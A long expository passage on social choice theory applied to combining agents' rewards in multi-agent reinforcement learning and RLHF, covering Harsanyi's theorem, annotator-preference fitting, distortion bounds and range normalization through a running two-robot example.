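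The designer must still choose the exponents, which determine whether equal percentage changes count equally for both agents. For the robots, A comes first if β/α is below about 0.47, C comes first if it is above about 3.8, and B comes first in between. Unlike the thresholds for w in a weighted sum, these thresholds don't change when the designer switches from crates to bottles, so a fixed zero removes the dependence on units.

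The third escape is to give up independence, so that a rule may rank A and B differently in two tables that differ only on C and D. Range normalization measures each return against the agent's best and worst returns, and the Borda count counts the policies an agent ranks lower. Baccelli shows that both can keep a weaker form of independence. To compare two policies, a range-normalized sum needs only each agent's returns under them and the gap between that agent's best and worst returns. The Borda count needs only each agent's order of the two policies and the number of policies between them.

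### The case against independence

Pearce argues that a rational and sympathetic observer must violate independence. The observer learns how each person ranks the alternatives but doesn't know what the alternatives are like for them. So the observer considers possible states of the world, each describing everyone's experience of every alternative, and gives alternative x a value u_s(x) in state s. After learning the rankings, the observer adds up each alternative's values over the states that fit those rankings. If everyone prefers x to y, u_s(x) is higher than u_s(y) in each of those states, so weak Pareto holds. If the observer treats people symmetrically, nobody is a dictator. By Arrow's theorem, the observer's ranking must then violate independence, so the observer must be using information from how people rank the other alternatives.

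The judgement of Solomon, which Piotr Dworczak suggested to Pearce, is an example. Two women claim a baby, and Solomon must give it to one of them. Each woman wants the baby herself, so their preferences between these two options don't help him choose. He then adds a third option, cutting the baby in half. One woman would rather see the baby go to her rival than see it cut in half, and Solomon gives her the baby.

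Arrow defended independence with the case of a candidate who dies after an election, arguing that the voters' rankings of the dead candidate should no longer matter. Pearce answers that the dead candidate is irrelevant as a candidate, but that the rankings may still help to show what voters think of the others.

Pearce's argument shows that a good rule will use other alternatives as evidence, but it does not show that the rule should interpret that evidence by their range or number. Sen had warned that many alternatives may happen to fall in a small interval while a large interval stays empty. The warning also applies to joint policies, because the policies in a table may just be the ones someone happened to train.

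### Whether comparisons come back in

Baccelli argues that range normalization and the Borda count both compare agents, even though they let every agent keep its own scale. When Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens published the first axioms for adding up range-normalized utilities, they had concluded that a group can do without such comparisons. In range normalization, the comparison is between percentages. Under B, agent 1 is 60% of the way from its worst return to its best, and agent 2 is 75% of the way. Changing an agent's factor or offset doesn't alter these percentages, so agent 2's is higher on any scale. The returns already allowed this comparison, but independence prevented the rule from using it. Baccelli classes the Borda count's comparison differently, because the number of policies an agent ranks below another is a fact about the agent but not a measure of its welfare.

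Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had already accepted that social choice requires comparing something, but doubted that the claim was profound, since even choosing a dictator involves a comparison. Baccelli holds that comparing people's names has little to do with comparing measurements. He concludes that every rule satisfying weak Pareto and non-dictatorship compares either welfare or some other personal data, and that giving up independence is one way to make such comparisons possible.

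This seems right, and agent 2 is in fact further along its range than agent 1. But adding the two percentages, unlike comparing them, assumes that each agent's full range matters equally, and no fact about the returns establishes that. The ranges are 10 parcels and 4 crates, and u1/10 + u2/4 ranks policies exactly as u1 + 2.5·u2 does, so the rule has set w at 2.5 parcels per crate, which happens to put B first.

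### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 John Harsanyi reached a weighted sum by another route, which starts from lotteries such as a coin toss between A and C before the shift. His aggregation theorem has three premises:

- each agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, which for the robots means expected return;
- the group also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using some function v of the joint policies;
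- if every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that

v(π) = a_1·u_1(π) + … + a_N·u_N(π) + b

for some weights a_i. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, proves this from a fact of linear algebra: if one linear function is zero wherever several others are all zero, it is a weighted sum of them. If the group must also prefer any lottery that is better for some agent and worse for none, the weights can all be positive.

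The robots show how the premises restrict v. A lottery with a 3/7 chance of A and a 4/7 chance of C gives them expected returns of 38/7 and 19/7. A lottery with a 19/21 chance of B and a 2/21 chance of D gives exactly the same. Both agents are indifferent, so the group must be too, and with v(D) set to 0 this means that

19·v(B) = 9·v(A) + 12·v(C).

Once the designer chooses values for A and C, the value of B follows. Choosing those two values amounts to choosing a_1 and a_2, and therefore w = a_2/a_1.

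The premises allow any positive w, so A, B or C may still come first. To fix w, the designer has to add a judgement, such as indifference between A for certain and a lottery that gives C with probability 13/14 and D otherwise. Then 10 + w = (13/14)·(2 + 4w), so w = 3. But this judgement is a comparison of agent 1's returns with agent 2's, which the premises left out.

Some statements of the theorem leave the weights implicit. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves writes the conclusion as a plain sum and notes that it holds only for suitably chosen utility scales. The choice of scales then takes the place of the weights w. The weights may also not be unique. If both robots have the same return u, weights of 1 and 1 give 2u, and so do weights of 3 and −1.

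Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Sen's, because it applies to one fixed set of agents' preferences and doesn't cover how the group's ranking would change if those preferences were different. Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, calls it a single-profile result for this reason. A rule for all tables must also specify what happens to the weights when the designer switches the unit from crates to bottles. The ranking depends on the units if the weights stay the same, and on which other policies are in the table if the weights adjust to each agent's range.

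A designer who prefers the minimum to a weighted sum has to reject one of the premises. In the earlier coin toss between returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10), the minimum of the expected returns is 5, but the expected minimum is 0. Ranking by the minimum of the expected returns puts the toss above either of its results. A group that follows expected utility cannot rank it that way, because the two results are equally good. Ranking by the expected minimum puts the toss below a guaranteed (1, 1), although each agent expects 5 from the toss. Greaves reports criticisms of both premises: some critics doubt that expected utility theory should govern the group's ranking, and people who value equality for its own sake have a reason to overrule unanimous preferences between lotteries.

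### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Harsanyi saw his theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the most total welfare. Sen objected that the numbers in the theorem only represent people's preferences over lotteries, and that welfare may follow a different scale. Suppose each robot's return belongs to an owner whose welfare is the square root of that return. Ranking policies by u1 + u2 then means adding the squares of the owners' welfare levels. This ranks A above B, 11 to 9, although total welfare is slightly higher under B, 4.18 to 4.16.

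Weymark added that the linear form is a convention. If each agent's expected utility is positive, squaring it leaves the agent's ranking of lotteries unchanged, but the group's function is no longer a weighted sum of the resulting numbers.

Greaves replies that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't pick out one quantity. Their meaning determined which outcomes were better for someone, but not whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. On this view, Harsanyi was free to define well-being precisely using choices between lotteries, and the dispute is a "semantic storm in a teacup". This reply works only if nothing else determines the sizes of welfare gains. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considers a different defence, by John Broome and Mathias Risse, which draws on the formal theory of measurement. He grants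 that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but finds it insufficient.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, accept Sen's demand for an independent measure of welfare. They start with a utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by total welfare, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Let z_i be agent i's welfare and f_i(z_i) its expected-utility number, scaled to include its weight. The group's value for a certain outcome must be an increasing function f of total welfare, and by Harsanyi's theorem it must also be a sum of the agents' numbers. For two agents, leaving out a constant,

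f(z1 + z2) = f1(z1) + f2(z2).

If the agents' welfare levels can vary enough independently, the only solutions are straight lines with the same slope. Expected utility and welfare then differ only in scale and offset, so anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that they haven't shown that the weights are equal, and they present the result as an answer to Sen, not as a foundation for utilitarianism. Someone who believes that welfare is the square root of expected utility can reject their assumption, since no weighted sum of u1 and u2 ranks all outcomes as √u1 + √u2 does.

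Hosoya draws the opposite lesson from a similar result, which combines Harsanyi's theorem with a parallel one for utility functions that measure how strong an improvement is. If the axioms of both theorems hold and people's situations can vary freely enough, the numbers that describe attitudes to risk must match the numbers that describe strength of improvement. Hosoya finds this match between two such different ideas suspicious, and blames Harsanyi's premise about unanimous indifference. When a lottery affects only one agent, that premise forces the group to adopt the agent's own attitude to risk. For example, if agent 1 is indifferent between 5 parcels for certain and an even chance of 0 or 10, the designer must be indifferent too, and cannot choose the certain 5 just to avoid a shift with no deliveries.

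## What an agent's return measures

The results so far treat each agent's scale and offset as arbitrary, but whether they are depends on where the reward came from. A reward may measure a quantity that other agents' rewards also measure, represent what a person wants, or exist only because it made training work.

### Three sources of reward

Suppose each robot at the loading dock earns what customers pay for its work, which is $2 for a parcel and $6 for a crate. The returns under A, B and C are then (20, 6), (12, 18) and (4, 24), and B has the highest sum, at $30. Switching to cents multiplies both robots' returns by 100, which changes no ranking under any of the six rules discussed earlier. The designer can compare the robots' gains, losses and levels, and zero means that a robot earned nothing. But these comparisons are of revenue, and if the robots have different owners, an extra dollar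 may matter more to the poorer owner.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, extend the idea of a common unit beyond money. Let φ_t(x) be the outcome x with t units of some good added. This good provides a unit for a person's utility u if

u(φ_t(x)) = u(x) + t

for every outcome and every feasible amount. Several people's utilities are comparable if one such unit works for all of them. Each utility can still have its own constant, so this makes gains and losses comparable but not levels. A planner who relies on these comparisons and otherwise accepts Arrow's axioms must add the utilities up.

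Measuring welfare in dollars doesn't guarantee a common unit in this sense. Economists often measure welfare by the income a person would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as they are. In an example from Caradonna and Raines, two tax reforms raise equal revenue, but the sum of these incomes is higher under one reform and the sum of comparable utilities is higher under the other. The same preferences may also fit several common units. For preferences over lotteries, one unit leads to Harsanyi's sum, another to a sum of range-normalized utilities and a third to Nash welfare, so someone still has to choose the unit. Caradonna and Raines also don't claim that the resulting numbers measure what people feel.

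A reward that represents a person's preferences supports fewer comparisons. At best, one can compare that person's gains with each other, but not with anyone else's.

Rewards tuned for training support the fewest comparisons between agents. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) explains that designers often find a reward by trial and error, checking what it makes the agent do in the training environment. A method called inverse reward design therefore treats the designer's reward only as evidence of what the designer wanted. It assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a reward if the resulting behaviour scores well under the true reward. The calculation depends only on that behaviour. Doubling a reward doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that optimizes exactly, so the size of the numbers is no evidence of how much is at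 stake.

Even comparisons within one agent may mislead when its reward includes training bonuses. If the designer adds half a point to agent 1's reward for each step towards the dock to speed up learning, agent 1 can get a higher return from a joint policy that involves more walking but delivers no more parcels. When a reward mixes dollars with such bonuses, a welfare function should use only the dollars.

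### The argument from arbitrariness

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, study how to choose one policy for several agents with different reward functions. They object to adding the rewards up, because the sum depends on each reward's scale and no observation of an agent's behaviour could reveal that scale. One can turn this objection into a general argument against comparing returns:

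1. An agent's behaviour fixes its reward only up to scale and offset.
2. Nothing else fixes the scale and offset.
3. So comparisons between different agents' returns have no content.

The first premise is safe to accept and, if anything, generous, since two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment may lead to different behaviour in another. An agent's mistakes don't reveal the scale of its rewards either. In a standard model of imperfect behaviour, described by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, an agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(k·Q), where Q is the return it expects after that action and k measures its "rationality". Doubling every reward and halving k leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

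The second premise is false for rewards in dollars, because the accounts show what a point stands for. It is plausible for rewards tuned for training, where a point may not stand for anything. For people's preferences, evidence other than choices may help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) models a decision as a build-up of noisy evidence that ends when the evidence reaches a boundary. Choices alone reveal only the product of the boundary and the strength of preference, so a careful person, who has a high boundary, can make the same choices with a weak preference as a hasty person with a strong one. Response times distinguish the two because the careful person takes longer.

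This still doesn't give two people a common scale unless the noise is equally strong in both, because doubling one person's boundary, strength of preference and noise together would change neither their choices nor how long they take to choose.

A designer can also accept both premises and openly set an exchange rate. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give each person n a utility function and an explicit weight w_n, and maximize the weighted sum, citing Harsanyi's theorem for this form. Other people can then see and dispute the weights. But even with equal weights, the exchange rate depends on the units of the utilities. Alamdari and colleagues avoid setting an exchange rate by adapting voting rules that use only each agent's ranking of policies.

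### Robbins and Harsanyi on comparing minds

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires assuming that what nobody can observe doesn't exist. The economist Lionel Robbins, the best-known sceptic about comparing people's satisfactions, argued only that no observation can show that one person is more satisfied than another, because each of us can look into our own mind but not into anyone else's. Writing in the 1930s, he told of a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as a man of the lowest caste. Robbins had no sympathy with the claim, but he thought he couldn't refute it on factual grounds. For him, treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was an ethical assumption, which economists could make as long as they didn't present it as science.

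Harsanyi replied that we compare minds the same way we draw other conclusions about things we can't observe. We assume that people with similar bodies, upbringing and behaviour feel similarly in similar circumstances, and we look for known causes when their feelings seem to differ. If two people matched in every observable respect, we would have no reason to suppose that one felt everything ten times as strongly as the other.

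Harsanyi's reply seems good enough to dismiss the Brahmin's claim, but it yields rough judgements rather than a precise exchange rate. It also doesn't justify the scales of the robots' rewards. Suppose one copy of agent 2 was trained on crates and another on bottles, and the two behaved identically. By Harsanyi's principle, there is no reason to think the second copy has ten times as much at stake.

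### Rewards fitted to choices between pairs

The developers of language models often learn rewards from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a program fits a reward that predicts their choices. The usual prediction rule is the Bradley–Terry model, under which an annotator picks x over y with probability

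1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

The difference r(x) − r(y) is therefore the logarithm of the odds that the annotator picks x over y. A constant added to every reward cancels out of this difference, so the data can identify only differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. A fitted reward has no meaningful zero, and comparing two annotators' fitted rewards doesn't show who is better off.

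How consistently the annotator chooses determines the scale of the reward. A difference of 1 means the annotator picks x about 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means about 95%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) allows annotators to differ in consistency by multiplying the reward by a personal factor before adding noise of a fixed size. The paper interprets this factor as the annotator's rationality, but the choices would look the same if it measured how much the annotator cared.

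Suppose the designer has lost the counts of parcels and crates and asks two annotators to compare the joint policies repeatedly. Annotator 1 cares only about parcels and picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and C over D 62%. If D's reward is set to 0, the fitted rewards for A, B and C are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which is a quarter of a point per parcel. Annotator 2 cares only about crates and ranks the policies C, B, A, D. The table shows how the sum of the two fitted rewards changes as annotator 2's choices become more consistent.

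| Annotator 2 picks B over A | Annotator 2 picks C over B | Annotator 2's rewards for A, B, C | Sums for A, B, C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 56% | 0.25, 0.75, 1 | 2.75, 2.25, 1.5 | A |
| 82% | 68% | 0.75, 2.25, 3 | 3.25, 3.75, 3.5 | B |
| 92% | 78% | 1.25, 3.75, 5 | 3.75, 5.25, 5.5 | C |

The three rows correspond to exchange rates of 1, 3 and 5 parcels per crate. Annotator 2 may have become more consistent by caring more about crates, reading the questions more carefully or sleeping better. The fitted numbers are the same in each case, so the sum gives a more consistent annotator more influence whatever the reason. If annotator 2 always picked C over B, no finite gap between the two rewards would fit best. The gap would keep growing until some setting in the training program stopped it, and that setting would determine the exchange rate.

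### One reward for everybody

Developers more often pool all the annotators' choices and fit a single reward, which limits how much a decisive annotator can affect the result. In the last row of the table, A wins 73% of its comparisons with B for annotator 1 and 8% for annotator 2, or 40% overall. If annotator 2 never chose A, A's overall share would fall only to 37%. In a sum of separately fitted rewards, annotator 2's influence would have no limit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a pooled fit ranks responses by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative, which is a version of the Borda count.

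*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) calculates each user's weight in the pooled fit. It describes each user's utility by a vector of preferences over features of the responses. If the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit points in the direction of a weighted average of these vectors. A user's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the user picks the first response. This is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for a user who is 99% sure, so decisive users count for less per unit of utility. As a user's utilities become large, the weight falls only in inverse proportion to them, so the user's contribution, which is the product of the two, levels off above zero. The paper therefore overstates the effect when it says that the most decisive users are ignored in the limit.

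Their simplest example still shows how far a pooled fit can differ from average utility. Suppose 70% of users gain 1 from a new response and 30% lose 10. The average change is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3. But the first group picks the new response 73% of the time, which alone makes up 51% of all choices. The pooled fit therefore scores the new response higher than the old one, and would do so even if the minority lost 1,000.

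### Identical choices, different welfare

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that, in general, no method can recover average utility from the same pooled data. In its model, every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user picks x over y with odds of e^(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β is the same for everyone. If a user picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

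Suppose that, with that value and a large set of responses, 19% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, and the other 81% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority picks a over any other response 99% of the time, and the majority picks the other response 61% of the time. Overall, a wins half its comparisons, and so does every other response. Yet the average utility of a is about 0.19, while that of any other response is about 0.08. If the minority's favourite were b instead, the data would look the same, so with one comparison from each user, no method can do better than guess which response has the highest average utility. The data would also look the same if everyone were indifferent among all the responses, in which case no response would be better than another.

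Gölz and colleagues call the resulting loss distortion. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.34 when β is 4.6. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average in direct comparisons, achieves this bound. The worst case for RLHF is higher. It grows at least in proportion to β for large β, and is at most the square of the bound above, or about 5.5 in this case.

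In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the original, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case where annotators mostly compare responses a and b with a third response, c, that the original model almost never gives. The fitted reward reflects how a and b each do against c, and can rank b above a even when a has far higher average utility. Since the trained model can't give c much more often than the original did, it puts nearly all its weight on b. If the method of choosing pairs makes some pairings much more common than others, the distortion has no upper limit.

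These bounds may not settle how well RLHF performs. Gölz and colleagues left open the case where the compared responses come from the original model itself. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a follow-up paper, co-authored by Haghtalab, whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

All these ratios depend on how the model normalizes utility. A ratio needs a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to every utility in the example with response *a* turns averages of 0.19 and 0.08 into 1.19 and 1.08, and the ratio drops from about 2.3 to 1.1. The shared β matters even more. It makes us interpret the majority's inconsistent choices as a sign that they care little. If those users were just hasty, and valued every response except *a* at 1, their choices would be the same, but the average utility would be 0.81 for the other responses and 0.19 for *a*,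 making *a* the worst response. The theorem shows how much welfare a method may lose even if everyone's noise is equal, and unequal noise adds to the uncertainty.

More data from each user solves part of the problem. Given β, many repeated choices by one person would reveal their utilities up to a constant. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on the structure of preferences, even two comparisons per annotator can be enough to work out how many people have each kind of preference. That would matter for the minimum and the product as well as the sum, since a single comparison per person can't distinguish general indifference from an even split between people with strong opposing preferences. But putting different people's utilities on one scale still requires an assumption about noise.

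### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep the pooled data but change how they fit the reward. The usual method fits the reward to match the percentage of people who choose each response. Their sign estimator fits it only to score the more popular response in each pair higher, whether that response won 51% or 99% of the choices.

This recovers the ranking by average utility if users' deviations from the average are symmetric, so that a deviation in one direction is as common as an equal deviation in the other. Let t be the average utility of x minus that of y. Each user picks x with the Bradley–Terry probability evaluated at t plus that user's deviation, and the share of users who pick x is the average of these probabilities. By symmetry, this share is half when t is 0, and it rises with t. So most choices favour x exactly when x has the higher average utility.

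Without symmetry, the sign estimator can fail in the same way as the usual method. In the example where 70% of users gain 1 and 30% lose 10, no equally large gains balance the minority's losses. Users still choose the new response more than half the time, so the sign estimator also ranks it higher. The estimator recovers only the direction of the average utility vector, not its length. This is enough to rank responses but not to add the result to another return.

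The sign estimator did better than the usual method in a simulation, even though the preferences didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption. Aouad and colleagues used 200 personas, each based on a real person's survey answers, and asked a language model how likely each persona was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs. They fitted a utility vector to each persona, generated choices from these vectors, and treated the vectors' average as the truth. The angle between the estimated and true average vectors was about 63° for the usual method and 41° for the sign estimator. The usual method's estimate disagreed with the true average on about 13% of pairs, compared with under 8% for the sign estimator's.

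That true average sums Bradley–Terry utilities that were fitted separately for each persona, with the same amount of noise for all of them. A persona whose answers were close to 0% or 100% therefore had more weight in the average, as annotator 2 did in the last row of the table. The sign estimator came closer to the average on that scale, but the experiment couldn't test whether the scale gave each persona the right weight.

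## Rescaling every agent to the same range

When a designer adds up returns, the agent with the larger numbers has more influence, whatever made them larger. Range normalization removes this effect by measuring each return against the agent's own best and worst. Let M_i be the highest return agent i can get under any joint policy and m_i the lowest. The normalized return is

(u_i(π) − m_i) / (M_i − m_i),

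which is 0 at the agent's worst outcome and 1 at its best, whatever the scale and offset of its returns. Relative utilitarianism is the rule that ranks joint policies by the sum of the normalized returns.

For the two robots, the ranges over A, B, C and D give w = 10/4 = 2.5 parcels per crate, which ranks B first. Counting bottles instead of crates multiplies both agent 2's returns and its range by 10, so B stays first.

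If we add a joint policy E, under which agent 1 rams the dock for a penalty of 30 points and agent 2 packs nothing, its returns are (−30, 0). Nobody would choose E, since D is better for agent 1 and no worse for agent 2, but adding it increases agent 1's range to 40.

| Joint policy | Returns | Normalized without E | Sum | Normalized with E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75, 0 | 0.75 |
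| A | (10, 1) | 1, 0.25 | 1.25 | 1, 0.25 | 1.25 |
| B | (6, 3) | 0.6, 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.9, 0.75 | 1.65 |
| C | (2, 4) | 0.2, 1 | 1.2 | 0.8, 1 | 1.8 |
| E | (−30, 0) | – | – | 0, 0 | 0 |

The exchange rate rises to 40/4 = 10 parcels per crate and C wins. The 8 parcels that separate A from C used to be 80% of agent 1's range and are now 20% of it. Any penalty above 6 points would have made C win, because it pushes w above 4. Kenneth Arrow knew of this problem in 1951. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) recounts that he called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because it is sensitive to options that nobody would choose.

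### Computing the range in a Markov game

A Markov game has far more than five joint policies, and harmful ones like E are usually among them. To find M_i, a designer can treat all the agents as one controller that picks everybody's actions, and train it on agent i's reward alone. Training it on the negative of that reward gives m_i. With N agents this takes 2N optimizations, each an ordinary single-agent problem. One more optimization, on the sum of r_i/(M_i − m_i), finds the best joint policy. The numerator doesn't need m_i subtracted, since a constant doesn't affect the ranking.

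The designer will often have to settle for approximate answers to these problems, because even ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million combinations of actions at every step. If a search misses an agent's best or worst return, the range comes out too small and the agent's weight too large, so an agent can gain influence because its task is hard to learn. For example, if the search for agent 1's best return stops at 7 parcels, w is 7/4 = 1.75 and A comes first.

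The worst returns depend heavily on penalties. If the designer raises the penalty for ramming the dock from 30 points to 300, to make agent 1 more careful, agent 1's range grows from 40 to 310. Each parcel then counts for about an eighth as much as before, even though the robots never incur the penalty under A, B or C.

### Which policies set the range

Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, distinguish the menu of currently available options from the larger set of options that could be available in some situation. Suppose a safety lock makes E unavailable. Normalizing over the menu then gives w = 2.5 and selects B, while normalizing over the larger set gives w = 10 and selects C.

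Peitler and Schlag derive both rules from axioms, but each rule has a drawback. If the menu sets the range, the ranking of two policies can change when a third becomes unavailable. With only A and B on the menu, each robot's favourite scores 1 and its other option 0, so the two policies tie. Any two-policy menu on which the robots disagree would produce the same tie, however much either robot stood to gain or lose. If the larger set determines the range, removing policies from the menu doesn't change how the remaining ones rank, but the ranking depends on how agents feel about policies that nobody can carry out. Under either rule, a third policy can affect the ranking of two others only if it extends some agent's range.

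Gonczarowski and Segev normalize over the Pareto frontier instead. This is the set of policies, including lotteries between policies, on which no Pareto improvement is possible. For the robots, it consists of A, B, C and the lotteries between A and B and between B and C. Agent 1's range is then 2 to 10 and agent 2's is 1 to 4, so w is 8/3 and B wins. E no longer affects the normalization because it isn't on the frontier.

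They use this range to define a policy's inefficiency as the highest average normalized return that any policy achieves, minus the policy's own average. B scores 0, A and C score about 0.08, and D scores about 0.88. Six axioms determine this measure up to a choice of unit. One of them, a form of independence, requires that removing some alternatives not change the differences in inefficiency between the others, provided each agent's best return and lowest return on the frontier stay the same. Because the measure doesn't depend on the scale or offset of any agent's returns, it can compare equilibria of different games, which the price of anarchy for summed payoffs cannot do without a common unit.

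The frontier excludes only policies that are bad for everyone. Suppose that under a joint policy F, agent 2 shoves agent 1's parcels off the dock to make room. Agent 1 loses 30 points and agent 2 packs a tenth of a crate more than under C, so the returns are (−30, 4.1). F is on the frontier because no other policy is as good for agent 2. It raises w to 40/3.1, or about 12.9, and C ranks first again. Few designers would seriously consider F, but it has nearly the same effect as E.

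The lowest return on the frontier can also be harder to find than the lowest return overall. With two agents, an agent's lowest return on the frontier is the best it can do while the other gets its maximum. With three or more, it may lie elsewhere on the frontier. Gonczarowski and Segev study the problem of giving one object to each person. Earlier work had shown that it is computationally intractable to decide whether a given person receives a given object in some efficient allocation, but they found a fast algorithm for the worst object a person can receive in any efficient allocation, which is enough for the normalization.

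The easiest option is to use the returns observed so far. If the designer has trained only B, C and D, the observed ranges are 6 parcels and 4 crates, which sets w to 1.5. If training then produces A, A ranks first at that rate. Updating the ranges to include A changes w to 2.5, and B ranks first again. Some training methods for social dilemmas keep updating the range, so the exchange rate changes during training. Ranges taken from single runs are even less stable, because one run in which agent 1 breaks down can have the same effect as E.

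| Policies that set the range | Agent 1's range | Agent 2's range | w | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0 to 10 | 0 to 4 | 2.5 | B |
| A, B, C, D, E | −30 to 10 | 0 to 4 | 10 | C |
| Pareto frontier | 2 to 10 | 1 to 4 | 2.67 | B |
| Pareto frontier with F | −30 to 10 | 1 to 4.1 | 12.9 | C |
| Observed: B, C, D | 0 to 6 | 0 to 4 | 1.5 | A |

Peitler and Schlag criticize Yves Sprumont's version of the rule, in which the planner supplies the set of relevant alternatives. They warn that a planner could then justify almost any decision by choosing the right set. The table supports their warning, since a designer can make A, B or C win without changing any returns. Range normalization therefore solves the problem of units, but the designer must still choose the set of alternatives, and that choice can be just as arbitrary.

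### The axioms behind the rule

Harsanyi's theorem leads to a weighted sum but leaves the weights open. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, settle them with axioms that apply across different sets of preferences over lotteries. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, compares a similar set of axioms with theirs, which are, roughly:

- monotonicity: if the group is indifferent between two lotteries and an agent with no preferences comes to favour one of them, the group doesn't turn against that lottery;
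- non-triviality: the group isn't indifferent whatever its members want;
- no ill will: the group doesn't simply reverse the preferences of an agent when nobody else has any;
- individualism: if no agent has any preferences, neither does the group;
- anonymity and continuity, now applied to preferences instead of returns;
- independence of redundant alternatives.

The last axiom replaces Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. An alternative is redundant if some lottery over the others is exactly as good for every agent. If agents change their preferences about redundant alternatives, and these remain redundant, the axiom requires the group's ranking of the other alternatives to stay the same. For example, a policy with returns (3, 1.5) is redundant for the robots, because a coin toss between B and D gives the same expected returns. Such a policy can't extend any agent's range. E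 isn't redundant, because no lottery over A, B, C and D gives agent 1 less than 0. The axiom therefore allows E to change the ranking of the others.

Dhillon and Mertens describe the change mainly as dropping Arrow's requirement that the group ignore how strong preferences are. In Brandl's example, one agent values three options at 1, 0 and α, and another values them at 0, 1 and α. It seems reasonable for the group to rank the third option last if α is close to 0 and first if α is close to 1. The weaker axiom allows the group's ranking to change in this way, but Arrow's independence doesn't, because each agent orders the options the same way in both cases.

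Continuity needs a careful definition, because relative utilitarianism violates the ordinary one. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) gives an example in which one agent's normalized utilities for three options are 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and another's are 0, 0.5 − ε/2 and 1. The sums are 1, 1 + ε/2 and 1, so the middle option wins for every positive ε, but all three tie at ε = 0. Some form of continuity is still necessary, because without it the other axioms would allow an agent's weight to depend on how many others share its exact preferences.

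Börgers and Choo give a simpler derivation. They infer from a planner's choices the rate at which the planner trades one agent's chance of getting its best outcome instead of its worst for another agent's. One percentage point of this chance is worth 0.1 parcels for agent 1 and 0.04 crates for agent 2, so a planner who trades these one for one has set w at 0.1/0.04, or 2.5. Three conditions, added to Harsanyi's, force the rate to be one for one. First, the rate between two agents must not depend on anyone else's preferences, so the planner can't give an agent extra weight because its tastes are unusual. Second, the rate must not change when agents change their minds about redundant alternatives. Given enough possible preferences, this makes each agent's weight constant, so the planner can't give less weight to tastes that seem bad. The third condition, anonymity, makes these weights equal.

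Their proof requires at least three agents and more than six times as many alternatives as agents, so it doesn't cover two robots with four policies. Gonczarowski and Segev's axioms yield relative utilitarianism for any number of agents and alternatives, provided that their form of independence refers to each agent's worst return overall instead of its lowest return on the frontier.

### Why researchers normalize

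Research on dividing goods often uses a closely related normalization, in which each agent's utilities for all the items add up to 1. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects seven reasons for using normalized utilities. Normalizing removes the effect of each agent's scale. Normalized utilities measure what share of its maximum an agent achieves, which may be what matters. They also give each agent an equal say, like one vote per person. In some settings, a utility between 0 and 1 can represent how certain an agent is to like an outcome.

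A fifth reason is that agents can't gain influence by multiplying the utilities they report. They can still gain it by exaggerating how bad the alternatives to their favorite are. If agent 1's owner reports returns of 10 under A and 0 under B, C and D, the range stays the same, but the normalized sums for A, B and C become 1.25, 0.75 and 1, so A wins instead of B.

Aziz's sixth reason, a technical one he calls somewhat "self-serving", is that researchers have little hope of proving that a method achieves a reasonable share of the maximum welfare unless utilities are bounded. For example, the distortion results for RLHF assume utilities between 0 and 1.

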